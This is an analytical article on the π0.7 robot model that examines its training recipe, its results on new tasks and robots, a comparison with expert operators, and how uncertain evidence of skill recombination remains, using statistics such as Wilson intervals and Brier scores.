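6. When the subtask instruction changes, or after four seconds, the world model starts on new images. The robot uses the old ones until they are ready.

The cycle repeats with "pick up the sweet potato" and so on. Tasks of this kind can take up to five minutes.

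On tasks that need dexterity, the researchers also strengthen the effect of the metadata with a technique called classifier-free guidance, which is common in image generators. At each of the five shifts from noise to movement, π0.7 computes the direction twice, once with the full prompt *C* and once with a prompt *C*′ that lacks the metadata. The guided direction is

∇ log π(*a* | *o*, *C*) + *β* × [ ∇ log π(*a* | *o*, *C*) − ∇ log π(*a* | *o*, *C*′) ]

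∇ log π is the direction in which the commands become more probable, and *β* sets the strength of the guidance, for which Ai and colleagues used 1.3, 1.7 or 2.2. Suppose the labels change a shift in one command from 4 units to 5. With *β* = 1.3, the guided shift is 5 + 1.3 × 1 = 6.3, so the robot exaggerates whatever separates fast, clean attempts from the average one.

By Bayes' rule, the ratio of π(*a* | *o*, *C*) to π(*a* | *o*, *C*′) is proportional to the probability that an attempt containing the movement *a* would have earned those labels. Guidance therefore favours movements that are typical of good attempts and rare in bad ones. It can only amplify a difference the model has already learned, so it depends on accurate labels. A very large *β* could also push the arms into movements that no recording contains.

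### From coaching to autonomy

To load an air fryer, a robot must be able to do each step and choose which one comes next. On a long, unfamiliar task, a coach watches the robot and chooses the steps for it, giving one command at a time.

Each coached attempt produces a transcript that pairs every command from the coach with the robot's camera images at that moment, the overall task and the earlier commands. After several attempts, the researchers fine-tune π0.7 on these transcripts to produce a high-level policy, a model that outputs the next command as text. This policy then replaces the coach, while the original π0.7 keeps controlling the arms. Nobody has to steer the robot by hand at any point, and on five tasks the automatic version roughly matched live coaching.

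Google had earlier used a similar division of labour. Lee recounts that in March 2023 it presented PaLM-E, a model that wrote commands such as "move the blue block to the left" for a smaller model to turn into movements. With RT-2, a few months later, Google dropped the smaller model and had the large one control the robot directly. Physical Intelligence has gone back to two levels, but its lower level is itself a large model that can follow a wide range of commands.

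Coaching takes much less effort than teleoperation, but it complicates the claim about recombination. On the air fryer task, a person worked out the order of the steps, and the high-level policy learned that order from transcripts of the same task. π0.7 itself carried out each step with an unfamiliar appliance, starting from wherever the last step had left things. That is difficult and is part of what Levine's argument requires. But if every new long task needs its own coaching sessions, the number of long tasks the robot can do grows only in proportion to the coaching. Faster growth would require a high-level policy that can plan tasks nobody has coached. Ai and colleagues describe this as a future possibility, in which a model would "think through" ways of doing a task before trying them.

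Coaching has not replaced demonstrations in commercial use either. According to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), the company opened a service in October 2026 for adapting its models, and customers still collect demonstrations, train a model on them, test it, and use its failures to decide what to record next.

### Do the labels work?

Ai and colleagues trained two reduced versions of π0.7 to find out how much the metadata and the earlier models' recordings contribute. One was trained without the speed, quality and mistake labels. The other had the labels but no recordings from autonomous evaluations, so it could not learn from the specialists' attempts. They tested both on four tasks: folding T-shirts and shorts, folding a button-up shirt, making espresso and building a box. The full model beat both versions on every task, and the gap was clearest in successes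 per hour.

Part of that gap is expected. Without a speed label, the model can't be told to work faster, so it should work at roughly the average pace of its data. The specialists had also been trained on these same four tasks, so removing their recordings takes away the model's best examples.

The comparison leaves out a fourth version, with neither the labels nor the evaluation recordings, so it cannot separate the benefit of making those recordings usable from the benefit the labels would bring on human demonstrations alone. A separate experiment on laundry recordings partly fills this gap, because the researchers varied data quality both with and without labels. The larger limitation for Levine's argument is that all four tasks were in the training data. The result shows that the labels help a robot do familiar jobs well, but not that they help it combine skills in new ways.

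Outside researchers have found smaller benefits. In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) added a quality label modelled on π0.7's when training three other VLAs. They used 5,000 demonstrations by people in a simulator and scored each one by how steadily it progressed towards its goal. They then fine-tuned the models on 24 target tasks.

| Model | Success without labels | Success with labels |
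|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.4% | 58.0% |
| SmolVLA | 5.1% | 8.8% |
| X-VLA | 25.8% | 27.8% |

Yan and colleagues trained each model three times with different random seeds. Labels helped in six of the nine comparisons, made no difference in one and hurt in two. On a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 78 of 240 trials with labels and 76 without. In every matched comparison for X-VLA, discarding the worse half of the data worked better than labelling it.

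These results are a weak test of π0.7's recipe. The simulated demonstrations total about 35 hours on one type of robot, so they contain much less variation for a label to mark than a mixture of data from failures, many robots and expert specialists. Fine-tuning on the target tasks may also have reduced the differences between the models. Still, the results suggest that a quality label helps little by itself, and that any large benefit depends on very mixed data.

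Such information can also be used outside the prompt. *Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with two action generators, one trained on successful attempts and one on failures. The second steers the first away from likely mistakes. The model consistently had higher success rates than existing VLAs on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Guidance in π0.7 instead steers away from the average attempt.

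### How the parts could help recombination

Levine's argument requires a model to separate a skill from the tasks in which it was recorded, and the subtask instructions are the part of the training recipe most clearly suited to that. If the same command accompanies recordings of drawers being opened in kitchens, bedrooms and laboratories, training should lead the model to link the command to opening drawers rather than to one chore. Shared commands also connect recordings from different robots and rooms, which matters because Redhardt and colleagues found that recombination failed when groups of modules appeared only with each other. But Ai and colleagues did not train a version of π0.7 without these detailed instructions. π0.7 follows them better than the company's earlier models, but it also differs from those models in several other ways.

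There is more direct evidence that subgoal images help. The researchers ran π0.7 with and without them, and the images improved its performance on the coached kitchen tasks and on folding laundry with the UR5e arms, but made little difference on short new tasks. An image may help by turning an unfamiliar instruction into the more familiar problem of moving things from where they are to where the image shows them. If so, some of the recombination takes place in the world model, which has to generate an image of a sweet potato in an air fryer's basket before π0.7 puts it there. The robot's success would then depend partly on how well image generators combine concepts, and they have far more training data than robots do.

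There is less evidence that the rest of the prompt helps. The researchers used joint control in all tests on unfamiliar robots, because earlier models had done about equally well with either control mode. Memory plausibly helps a robot keep track of a sequence of steps, and π0.7 did well on tasks that require memory, but those tests did not isolate its effect on new combinations of skills.

The metadata labels should help recombination indirectly. If they make mixed data safe to use, the company can train on more varied recordings, and outside studies found that variety matters most. Ai and colleagues tested these two steps separately. They found that the labels improved results on familiar tasks, and that removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt results on new ones. They did not use new tasks to test a version without labels, which would have shown whether the labels themselves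 help a robot recombine skills.

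## Which untrained tasks did π0.7 perform, and how well?

The complete model did face new tasks in other experiments. In the easiest, it followed household instructions in kitchens it had never seen, and in the hardest, it folded shirts with a pair of arms that had never handled laundry. Ai and colleagues mostly compared it with the company's earlier general models, π0.5 and π0.6. These comparisons show how much the company's models have improved, but not which of the changes in π0.7 caused the improvement.

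The researchers gave exact results for only one of these experiments, shirt folding, and showed the others as bars in charts. Some bars show the success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the robot finishes the job. Others show task progress, which is the average share of the available points the robot earns. Loading an air fryer, for example, is worth four points, one each for opening the fryer, picking up the sweet potato, putting it in and closing the fryer. A robot that always completes the first two steps and then always drops the potato has a task progress of 50% and a success rate of zero.

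### Unfamiliar rooms and unusual requests

The broadest test took place in four kitchens and two bedrooms that do not appear in the training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot received three to six successive instructions towards a goal. It had to tidy and rearrange things, open or close furniture, and clean up spills. The score was the share of instructions it carried out correctly. π0.7 did much better than both earlier models, and Ai and colleagues describe its success rate as high.

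Scoring each instruction separately is fairly lenient. If a robot follows nine in ten instructions and its mistakes are independent, it follows three in a row 73% of the time and six in a row 53% of the time. The unfamiliar rooms were less novel than the instructions, since π0.5 had already worked in homes outside its training data. The researchers could not easily tell how new the instructions were, because the training data covers so much.

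Physical Intelligence asked the robot to rearrange objects on an office desk and deliberately worded some of the requests oddly. The ordinary requests included picking up the spoon or putting it to the left of the fork. The odd ones described an object indirectly, such as the thing somebody would use to eat soup or the fruit on the largest plate. All three models coped with the ordinary wording. π0.7 was clearly ahead on the indirect requests, and it did better still when the world model supplied subgoal images.

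The arm makes the same movement whether somebody asks for the spoon or for the thing to eat soup with. The experiment therefore tests language comprehension, much as Google's trial with the photograph of Taylor Swift did, and has little to do with combining physical skills. It still matters for the later tests, because people can coach a robot through a new task only if it can interpret their instructions.

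### Doing the opposite of the training data

Robot models often ignore instructions in familiar scenes, and the training objective helps to explain why. In Physical Intelligence's recordings of table clearing, the robot puts rubbish in the trash bin and dishes in a bussing bin, the tub that restaurant staff use to collect them. If robots always do the same thing in a given scene, then

*p*(*a* | *o*, *l*) = *p*(*a* | *o*)

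where *a* is the recorded action, *o* the observations and *l* the instruction. A model that ignores *l* can then predict the recordings just as well as one that reads it, so training has no reason to favour the model that reads it.

Ai and colleagues built two tasks around this weakness. In the first, the robot had to reverse the usual sorting of 12 objects, putting seven plates, cups, bowls and utensils in the trash and five pieces of rubbish in the bussing bin. It earned a point for each object it placed as instructed. A robot that sorted them the usual way would score zero, and one that sorted at random would average 50%, so only a score well above half would show that the robot follows the instruction reliably.

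In the second task, the robot had to move a plate of frozen food from the microwave to the fridge. The company had collected recordings only of food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. Opening and closing the two doors earned four of the six points, so a robot could reach 67% task progress without touching the food. The other two points were for taking the plate out of the microwave and putting it in the fridge.

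π0.7 improved substantially on the earlier models in both tasks. With the microwave and the fridge, subgoal images were critical. The world model could draw the plate in the fridge on request, which gave π0.7 a target that its own recordings of this chore would not have suggested.

The microwave task comes close to a true held-out combination. Ai and colleagues illustrate their prompts and training data with examples, including one of a robot taking a plate of food out of a microwave and another with the command to put ketchup in a fridge. So π0.7 had probably practised both halves of the task, though not together. The reversed table clearing is a less clear example, since another sample command is "throw away the silver spoon".

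Exceptions like that spoon may have made the difference. The Berkeley network that was trained with each object paired with only one container and one button almost always failed on other combinations. π0.7 was trained on a far more mixed set of recordings, in which dishes also went into dishwashers and cupboards. Those other chores may be why it did not simply repeat what it had learned from one.

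### Short tasks that nobody had recorded

Neither of these tests required the robot to handle objects in an unfamiliar way. For that, the researchers chose several short jobs for which they had collected no robot data:

- pressing the plunger of a French press all the way down through the coffee
- scooping rice and pouring it into a rice cooker
- wiping office items, such as a ruler and a pair of headphones, with a cloth
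- spinning things that turn, such as a gear set and a desk fan

In this experiment, the robot received no coaching, only an instruction with or without subgoal images. The score was its success rate. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 can work well on such tasks straight away.

Some of these tasks test recombination better than others. Pressing a plunger is almost a single skill, and the robot only has to apply it to a new object. Wiping headphones is similar if the recordings contain plenty of wiping, though headphones have an awkward shape and move when a cloth pushes them. The rice task is the best test of the four because it has three steps that depend on each other. The robot has to pick up the scoop in a way that lets it dig into the rice, and then keep the scoop level until it reaches the cooker.

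The published scoring rules are clear for the French press and the rice, but they do not cover wiping or spinning. It is therefore hard to know whether a robot could pass just by touching the headphones with the cloth or had to clean the whole surface.

### Long tasks with a coach

The kitchen appliance tasks were much harder. Ai and colleagues chose three: loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, emptying an air fryer onto a plate, and toasting half a bagel. The recordings from the company's robots contained no examples of these tasks, although similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets. An attempt could last five minutes, or 15,000 commands in 600 to 1,000 batches. Each batch had to start from wherever the previous one left the arms.

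Given a single command, the robot did part of the air fryer task but did not complete it. Ai and colleagues call this a reasonable attempt, while The Decoder reports that the model fails without guidance, and both descriptions are fair.

Levine acknowledged this limit in a TechCrunch interview, which BusinessGhana republished: "You can't tell it, 'Hey, go make me some toast'." He said it tends to work quite well if somebody explains which part of the toaster to open and which button to push.

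With coaching, the robot received a separate command for each step. Ai and colleagues list five for the air fryer: grip the handle with the left gripper, pull the fryer open with the same gripper, pick up the potato with the right gripper, put it in, and close the fryer. For the bagel, the commands specified which knob to turn and which gripper to use. The coach therefore chose the order of the steps, the arm and the part of the appliance. π0.7 still had to find the handle, grip it in a workable place, pull in the right direction and carry on from there.

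With this coaching, π0.7 did much better than the earlier models on all three tasks, in a room that was as unfamiliar to the robot as the tasks were. π0.5 and π0.6 did very poorly, which Ai and colleagues attribute to the models' inability to follow such commands.

How often the coached robot finished a task is less clear, because the researchers reported only task progress. The two measures constrain each other. Suppose a task has *M* points, success means earning all of them, and the average task progress is *P*. Every failed attempt loses at least one point, so the success rate *s* must satisfy

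1 − *M*(1 − *P*) ≤ *s* ≤ *P*

and it also cannot fall below zero. The following table shows what a task progress of 90% would mean. That figure is only an illustration and does not come from the experiments.

| Task | Points | Possible success rate at 90% progress |
|---|---|---|
| Emptying the air fryer | 2 | 80% to 90% |
| Loading the air fryer | 4 | 60% to 90% |
| Moving food from microwave to fridge | 6 | 40% to 90% |
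| Toasting a bagel | 7 | 30% to 90% |

A high bar is therefore weak evidence of how often the robot would deliver a toasted bagel. The only available success rates for the air fryer come from an anecdote in which better wording raised the rate from 5% to 95%.

Under the scoring rules, the tasks were also more modest than their names suggest. The task of cooking a sweet potato ended when the robot closed the air fryer, and it earned nothing for setting a temperature or a timer. Emptying the air fryer meant tipping out eight fake fries. The bagel task was closest to a complete kitchen job. The robot had to open the toaster oven, put the bagel in, close the oven, turn the knob, fetch a plate from an overhead cabinet, take out the toast and serve it.

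#### Replacing the coach

A trained high-level policy roughly matched the live coach on five tasks: the three appliance tasks, scooping rice, and moving food from the microwave to the fridge.

A robot can toast a bagel without a person's help if somebody has coached it through the job several times and the company has trained a policy on the transcripts. Levine's remark about toast still holds for tasks that nobody has coached.

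The comparison also suggests that most of the remaining lost points come from the movements themselves. If a trained policy does about as well as a watching person, better choices of the next step would probably not help much. With a single command, choosing the next step is the bigger problem, since the same π0.7 can do each step much better once it is told which step to do. Part of that improvement may come from the wording, however, because a command that names the handle and the hand also makes the movement easier to choose.

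### Familiar tasks on unfamiliar robots

In the remaining experiments, the robot performed a task that appeared in the training data only with a different robot. Ai and colleagues ordered these tests by how much the two robots differed, and measured task progress.

| Task | Robots in the recordings | Robot in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several types, with one or two arms | Two light arms | All three models did well |
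| Putting a pouch in a backpack; nesting food containers | Two UR5e arms | Two light arms | π0.5 did badly, π0.6 and π0.7 well |
| Putting shirts in a grocery bag | Two light arms | One UR5e arm | π0.7 did much better than the earlier models |
| Folding towels and T-shirts | Mostly two light arms, never the UR5e pair | Two UR5e arms | π0.7 succeeded, and did better with subgoal images |

The company's earlier models could already do some of the easier transfers. π0.7 stood out when the new robot needed a different way of doing the job. With the light arms, people had held the grocery bag open with one gripper and put the shirt in with the other. The UR5e has a single arm and can't do that, but it is taller and reaches further, and π0.7 used it to lift each shirt and lower it into the bag from above.

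Folding is harder because every grasp has to be accurate and each fold depends on the one before. The UR5e pair adds to the difficulty because its arms are heavy and its grippers are relatively imprecise. Its arms stand on either side of the table, whereas the light arms stand along one edge, and it accepts 20 commands a second instead of the 50 that the other robots take. Copying the joint angles from the recordings would send the grippers to the wrong places.

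π0.7 changed its grasp as well. People who fold with the light arms often tilt the gripper and press the cloth against the table before they lift it. On the UR5e arms, π0.7 came down vertically, which suits their shape better. Ai and colleagues call such strategies emergent. The UR5e recordings of other tasks presumably contain many vertical grasps, so the model may have combined a way of gripping from one set of recordings with a sequence of folds from another. That would still be recombination, and it would require less invention than the word "emergent" suggests.

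If this kind of transfer between robots becomes reliable, each task may need recordings on only one type of robot. A company with 100 tasks and ten types of robot could then cover all 1,000 pairings with 100 sets of recordings, made on the robots that people find easiest to steer. The savings would be largest for heavy industrial arms, on which demonstrations are slow and expensive. But for a fixed number of robot types, the number of pairings grows only in proportion to the number of recorded tasks, so transfer between robots would not by itself produce the acceleration that Levine described.

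### A comparison with ten expert operators

The researchers compared π0.7's shirt folding with that of ten people teleoperating the same robot. They were among the most experienced 2% of the company's teleoperators, with an average of 375 hours of experience. All had worked extensively with the light arms, but none had folded a shirt with the two UR5e arms. Each made three attempts without a warm-up. The starting position, time limit and scoring were the same as for π0.7, which used subgoal images.

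| | Task progress | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 | 85.6% | 80% |

The shirt started flat on the table, which is much easier than pulling one out of a laundry basket. The maximum score was six, with three points for the folds and up to three for the quality of the result. A fold counted if its edge was within five inches (about 13 cm) of the intended line. Only a score of six was a success, so a shirt with three acceptable folds and an untidy finish was a failure.

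Because success meant full marks, the table also reveals how the failures went. If *f* is the average progress in failed attempts, then

*P* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *f*

This gives *f* = (0.856 − 0.80) / 0.20 = 0.28 for π0.7, or about 1.7 of the six points, and 0.53 for the operators, or about 3.2 points. When the operators failed, they tended to get closer to finishing, while π0.7 more often went wrong early and did not recover. The operators failed only about six times, so this is a hint at most.

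#### How much could the rates be off?

Thirty attempts are too few to establish that two success rates are equal. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the results. For an observed rate *p* in *n* attempts, its ends are

[ *p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here is the interval for an observed rate of 80%:

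| Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 24 of 30 | 63% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

The researchers do not state how many shirts π0.7 folded. If it also made 30 attempts, the true difference between π0.7 and the expert operators could plausibly be 20 percentage points in either direction. The results are therefore compatible with π0.7 being as good as the operators, clearly worse or clearly better.

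The operators' success rate of 80.6% also doesn't match the published 30 attempts, of which 24 successes would make 80.0% and 25 would make 83.3%. It would fit 25 successes in 31 attempts, or 29 in 36. Ai and colleagues do not explain the mismatch. It hardly affects the comparison, but either the number of attempts was not exactly 30 or the rate was not simply successes divided by attempts.

The operators' 30 attempts were not independent either, because ten people made three each. If some operators were much more skilled than others, the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The comparison also slightly favours the operators because they could learn from their first two attempts, whereas π0.7 had the same parameters for every shirt.

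More importantly, the experts were steering an awkward machine on a task they had never tried with it. Any of them could easily have folded the shirt by hand, and they would probably have improved with practice on the UR5e arms. π0.7 transferred the skill about as well as experienced operators did on their first few attempts, which is remarkable for a robot model. The result does not show that it folds as well as a person folding by hand, or as well as a practised operator.

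### More failures, and simpler tasks

Ai and colleagues report that, overall, the robot fails in fewer than one in ten attempts at many familiar tasks, and in two to four out of ten when the task or its pairing with the robot is new. The range for new tasks can only cover tests that measured success, so it may not apply to the coached appliance tasks.

The gap between familiar and new tasks would probably be wider if they were equally difficult. The familiar tasks include making espresso, building boxes and peeling vegetables, whereas the new ones include pushing down the plunger of a French press and spinning a fan. π0.7 presses the plunger less reliably than it makes espresso, although that task is easier, so it still has a good deal to learn about unfamiliar objects.

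Levine expected a different complaint, that "the tasks are kind of boring". He told TechCrunch that people can always make this objection to a demonstration of generalization in robotics, and added, "The robot is not doing a backflip." According to BusinessGhana, he replied that a robot that generalizes will always look less dramatic than a choreographed stunt but is considerably more useful.

He is right that a spectacular movement would be poor evidence for his argument. Engineers can spend months training a robot to do a backflip, and the result shows only that it can do a backflip. How it handles an ordinary chore that nobody prepared it for is better evidence of how it will handle other unfamiliar chores. There is also a market for dull work. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence reported that one customer had a robot removing rough edges from spacers after four days, though it did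 this by fine-tuning a model rather than prompting one.

The stronger objection is that many of the new tasks require little precision. A potato can land anywhere in the basket, and a fan spins wherever the gripper pushes a blade. A robot can join two skills in such tasks even if the first ends a few centimetres from where it should. Making espresso allows much less error, because the robot has to lock the filter holder into the machine, but π0.7 had trained on that task. The company's closest test to one that was both unfamiliar and exacting was folding shirts with the UR5e arms, but the training data already included the sequence of folds. No experiment tested whether π0.7 could work out a new sequence of precise steps on its own.

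## Why were the researchers surprised, and were the tasks really new?

Ashwin Balakrishna could usually guess a robot model's abilities once he knew its training data well. "I'm rarely surprised," he told TechCrunch, in an interview that BusinessGhana republished. He said he was "genuinely surprised" for the first time in the months before π0.7's release, when he bought a gear set at random, asked the robot to rotate one of the gears, and saw it succeed.

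In the company's post, Ai and colleagues also write that "to our surprise" the robot could consistently fold shirts with the UR5e arms, and that these arms are among the robots with the least data in the training set. But Lucy Shi told TechCrunch that it is "very hard to track down where the knowledge is coming from", and just as hard to tell where the model will succeed or fail.

Levine was surprised by how little the company had to do to control different robots with one model. He told Automated that the model always outputs a list of about 38 numbers, enough for the most complex robot the company has used. A simpler robot uses only part of the list, and the rest are zeros. The model infers from the camera images which robot it is controlling.

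### The unicorns in the Andes

Levine compared π0.7 with GPT-2, a 2019 language model known for a mock news report about unicorns in the Andes. Recalling when researchers first came across GPT-2, he asked, "Where the heck did it learn about unicorns in Peru?" He found it special to see such odd combinations in robotics.

However, that combination came from a prompt written by a person, not from GPT-2. In the prompt, published in OpenAI's announcement of the model, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), a scientist finds a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a remote Andean valley. GPT-2's continuation called the animals "four-horned", although unicorns have one horn.

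The comparison is closer than it first looks, because a person also gives π0.7 the odd combination, by asking for a sweet potato in an air fryer, and the model has to carry it out coherently. But a mistake like the four horns does little harm to a story, while a robot that pulls on the wrong part of an appliance can't continue the task.

OpenAI also noted beside the unicorn story that GPT-2 had taken ten tries to produce it. The company had picked all its published samples by hand, and said that even on very common topics only about half of the model's texts were reasonable. If one continuation in five is good, the chance of getting at least one good one in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The story therefore showed that GPT-2 could write such a text, but not how often it would. Balakrishna's anecdote about a single gear that turned has the same limitation, so the formal test of spinning objects,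 which included a gear set, is better evidence.

### How much is surprise worth as evidence?

An expert's surprise is informative if the expert's expectations are usually right. Let *R* be the hypothesis that π0.7 recombines skills, *N* the hypothesis that it can do only what its recordings show, and *E* a success on a task that seems new. By Bayes' rule,

P(*R* | *E*) / P(*N* | *E*) = [ P(*R*) / P(*N*) ] × [ P(*E* | *R*) / P(*E* | *N*) ]

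Balakrishna is in effect saying that P(*E* | *N*) was small when he says he was surprised. Suppose he had put it at 5%, and that a model that recombines skills would succeed 80% of the time. The success then multiplies the odds of *R* against *N* by 16.

But he may have overlooked a recording that closely resembles the task. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one exists, and that even a model that cannot recombine skills would succeed 80% of the time with its help. P(*E* | *N*) is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 27.5%, and the factor falls from 16 to about 3. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the factor depends on how well he knows the data. π0.7's data are hard to know because they come from so many sources. Balakrishna may have been surprised because the model had become more capable, or because he knew its data less well than he thought.

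By this standard, the surprise about shirt folding counts for more than the surprise about the gear. A company knows which of its robots it used to record laundry folding, but it is much harder to know whether anything like a turning gear appears somewhere in the recordings.

People are also more likely to remember the gear that turned than the objects that didn't. If researchers make 20 casual requests and each has a 5% chance of working by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will work. The company noticed π0.7's new ability when it asked the model to operate "a variety of kitchen appliances". Its results for long tasks cover an air fryer and a toaster oven, but Ai and colleagues do not say how many other appliances they tried.

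Written predictions would largely solve both problems. Before testing a model, each researcher could write down a probability of success for, say, 40 unfamiliar tasks. A standard way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score,

*B* = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

where *p*ᵢ is the forecast for task *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If Balakrishna had scored 0.1 on earlier models and 0.3 on π0.7, and had nearly always expected too little of π0.7, his surprise would be strong evidence that the model had gained a new kind of ability. If he had been too optimistic as often as too pessimistic, it would show only that the model had become harder to predict.

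Nobody at the company appears to have recorded such forecasts, since the paper and the post contain none and the researchers mentioned none in the interviews. Shi has trouble foreseeing the model's failures as well as its successes, so her remark is at least as consistent with the model being hard to predict as with it repeatedly exceeding expectations.

The researchers also had an interest in sounding impressed. When they spoke to TechCrunch, Physical Intelligence was reportedly discussing a funding round that would raise its valuation from $5.6 billion to $11 billion. This is a reason to prefer evidence that others can check, though it doesn't suggest the researchers were insincere.

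### Where had the model seen an air fryer?

After the robot used an air fryer, Physical Intelligence's researchers searched the training data for recordings that could have taught it how. Published accounts differ on what they found.

| Account | Recordings from the company's robots | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| Ai and colleagues, company post | Two, from a home, in which a robot closes an air fryer | Recordings of a Franka robot arm from DROID, an open dataset; no number given |
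| Ai and colleagues, paper | None of this task | Similar appliances in other contexts, in videos of people and outside datasets |
| BusinessGhana, from TechCrunch | One, in which a different robot pushes an air fryer closed | One open-source recording, in which another robot puts a plastic bottle inside |
| The Decoder | Two, in which a robot closes an air fryer | A DROID clip in which the arm opens the drawer and puts a bottle inside |

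TechCrunch's two recordings are probably one of the company's own and the one from DROID, so the company's post lists at least one more. More importantly, neither count includes the videos of people or the pictures and text from the web, and the world model could have learned from those what an open air fryer looks like. "Two episodes" counts only the robot recordings that somebody found, and π0.7 had more than those to draw on.

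The labels on the company's own recordings show why the search was difficult. One reads "push the frying basket into the airfryer". The other reads "put the basket of the airfryer on the leftmost side of the counter", which sounds more like moving the basket than closing the appliance. Both spell "airfryer" as one word, so a simple text search for "air fryer" would have missed them.

#### The Decoder's objection

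Ai and colleagues describe the recordings as quite different from what their mobile robot did in the test. The Decoder disagreed after looking at the DROID clip in the company's video. In the clip, a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is almost the same as what the mobile robot did with a sweet potato.

The objection is strong. The DROID clip shows two of the four steps that earned points, opening the air fryer and putting something in, and the company's recordings show a third, closing it. The only step without a known counterpart is picking up a sweet potato, which is routine for a model that has handled many kinds of food. So the task was not a strictly held-out combination, because the DROID arm had already both opened the appliance and put something in it. The robot, the object and the setting were new. The air fryer task therefore has more in common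 with folding shirts on the UR5e arms than the company's presentation suggests, because both partly test whether a known sequence carries over to another robot.

It doesn't follow that π0.7 merely recalled the clip. If it had stored the whole sequence in a usable form, a single instruction should have been enough, but the robot got stuck partway until a coach gave it one command at a time. Learning the task from one clip of another robot would also be an achievement. Robots have usually needed many demonstrations on the same machine, and π0.7 had to adapt to a different arm, different camera positions and a differently shaped object.

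The researchers could test how much the clip mattered by removing it and the other air fryer recordings, retraining the model and repeating the task. Retraining is expensive, but they trained eight versions of π0.7 from scratch for an experiment on laundry data. If the robot still loaded the air fryer, the objection would be much weaker. They could also build an appliance with an unusual catch or hinge, which nobody could have recorded. Balakrishna's gear set is a partial version of this test, but anybody can buy one, so it may well appear in somebody else's recordings.

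### Can anyone tell what is new?

Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the problem extends beyond air fryers. They write that with so much varied data, it is difficult to establish which tasks are truly "seen" or "unseen". They did not deliberately collect data for the new tasks, but related skills may appear elsewhere in the data under another label, or as an incidental part of another task. For example, a robot clearing a counter may push a drawer shut with its elbow, and annotators would be unlikely to mention it.

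The Decoder compares this with the debate over data contamination in language models. If a test question also appears in a model's training text, a correct answer may show only that the model has memorized it. Developers can search the text for the question's wording, though this will miss paraphrases, or write new questions after training.

Contamination is harder to detect in robot data because the lighting, camera position and movements differ between any two recordings of the same task. Researchers therefore have to decide how similar a recording must be to count as contamination. But contamination probably inflates the results less than it does for language models. A language model can be right by repeating a memorized answer word for word, whereas a robot that repeats memorized movements will miss the handle if the air fryer stands ten centimetres further to the left. Even with a close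 match in its data, the robot has to adapt what it learned.

Ai and colleagues also question whether it matters if a behaviour is wholly new or a new combination of familiar parts. They accept that π0.7 may be mainly "remixing" skills from other situations, but say that this is the essence of compositional generalization. They argue that the practical result is similar either way, because a user can ask for a task without first collecting data for it.

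This is right for the user, because somebody who wants a cooked potato has no reason to care whether another robot once put a bottle into an air fryer. The definition is also reasonable, since nobody expects recombination to work without familiar parts.

But Levine's argument about growth depends on how much a new task can differ from the recorded ones. With 10 robots, 20 appliances and 50 foods, there are 10,000 possible tasks. If the model has already learned about the robots and foods from other tasks, it might need only one recording of each appliance in use, with any robot and any food, or 20 in total. It might instead need a recording of every food in every appliance, or 1,000 in total. It might need none, if it can use an unfamiliar appliance based on its general training. The air fryer result is consistent with all three possibilities, because nobody knows whether the DROID clip was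 necessary, or whether one of the videos shows a person putting a potato into an air fryer.

There is also a kind of remixing that could never produce the growth Levine described. Suppose a model can do a task only if its data include a near match, and each recording has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a near match for a given task. With *D* recordings, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*D*

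| Recordings | Chance of a near match |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% |

Each new recording adds a little less than the one before, so the number of tasks the model can do never grows faster than the data. The model would still seem more and more general, because it would succeed at a growing share of the requests people thought of, and researchers would find it harder to trace where it had learned each task. Their experience with π0.7 fits this description, but it also fits true recombination. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to test tasks whose relation to the data is known or measure how abilities grow as data are added.

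### From 5% to 95% in half an hour

Shi told TechCrunch that the robot succeeded only 5% of the time in an early air fryer experiment. The researchers spent about half an hour refining how they explained the task to the model, and the success rate rose to 95%. She blamed the initial failures on the team's prompt engineering, meaning how it worded instructions for the model.

TechCrunch did not report the two wordings or the number of attempts. A rate of exactly 5% requires at least 20 attempts, and a jump from 1 success in 20 to 19 in 20 would be too large to be luck. Nobody retrained the model in that half hour, so it must already have been able to make the necessary movements, but the first explanation did not trigger them. Similarly, the Berkeley network that Wang and colleagues trained on four tasks seemed to have the skills but could not select the right ones for an unfamiliar instruction.

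A failure on a new task is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a skill until somebody has tried explaining the task in several ways. Before the rewording, an observer would have wrongly concluded that π0.7 could not use an air fryer. Knowing the training data thoroughly would not have prevented that mistake, because the outcome depended on the wording.

Levine told Automated that good jobs for a learning robot include occasional failures that are "hard to predict in advance", because the robot can learn from resolving them. Such jobs make sense for a company gathering experience, but less so for a customer who needs to know beforehand whether a job is safe to leave to a robot.

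Success rates are also harder to interpret, because each one depends on both the model and the wording of the instructions. Suppose half of ordinary users' explanations of the air fryer task worked as well as Shi's final version (95%) and the other half as badly as her first (5%). Users would then see a success rate of 50%. If only one explanation in five were good, they would see 23%. A company that reports 95% after careful rewording is accurate about what the model can do, but not about what a new owner will get on the first day.

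Choosing the best wording can also exaggerate the result. Suppose researchers test ten wordings ten times each, and every wording has a true success rate of 60%. On average, the highest-scoring wording will succeed in about 83% of its attempts. To avoid this exaggeration, they need to choose a wording and then measure its success rate in new attempts. Ai and colleagues do not say whether they did so for the published tests.

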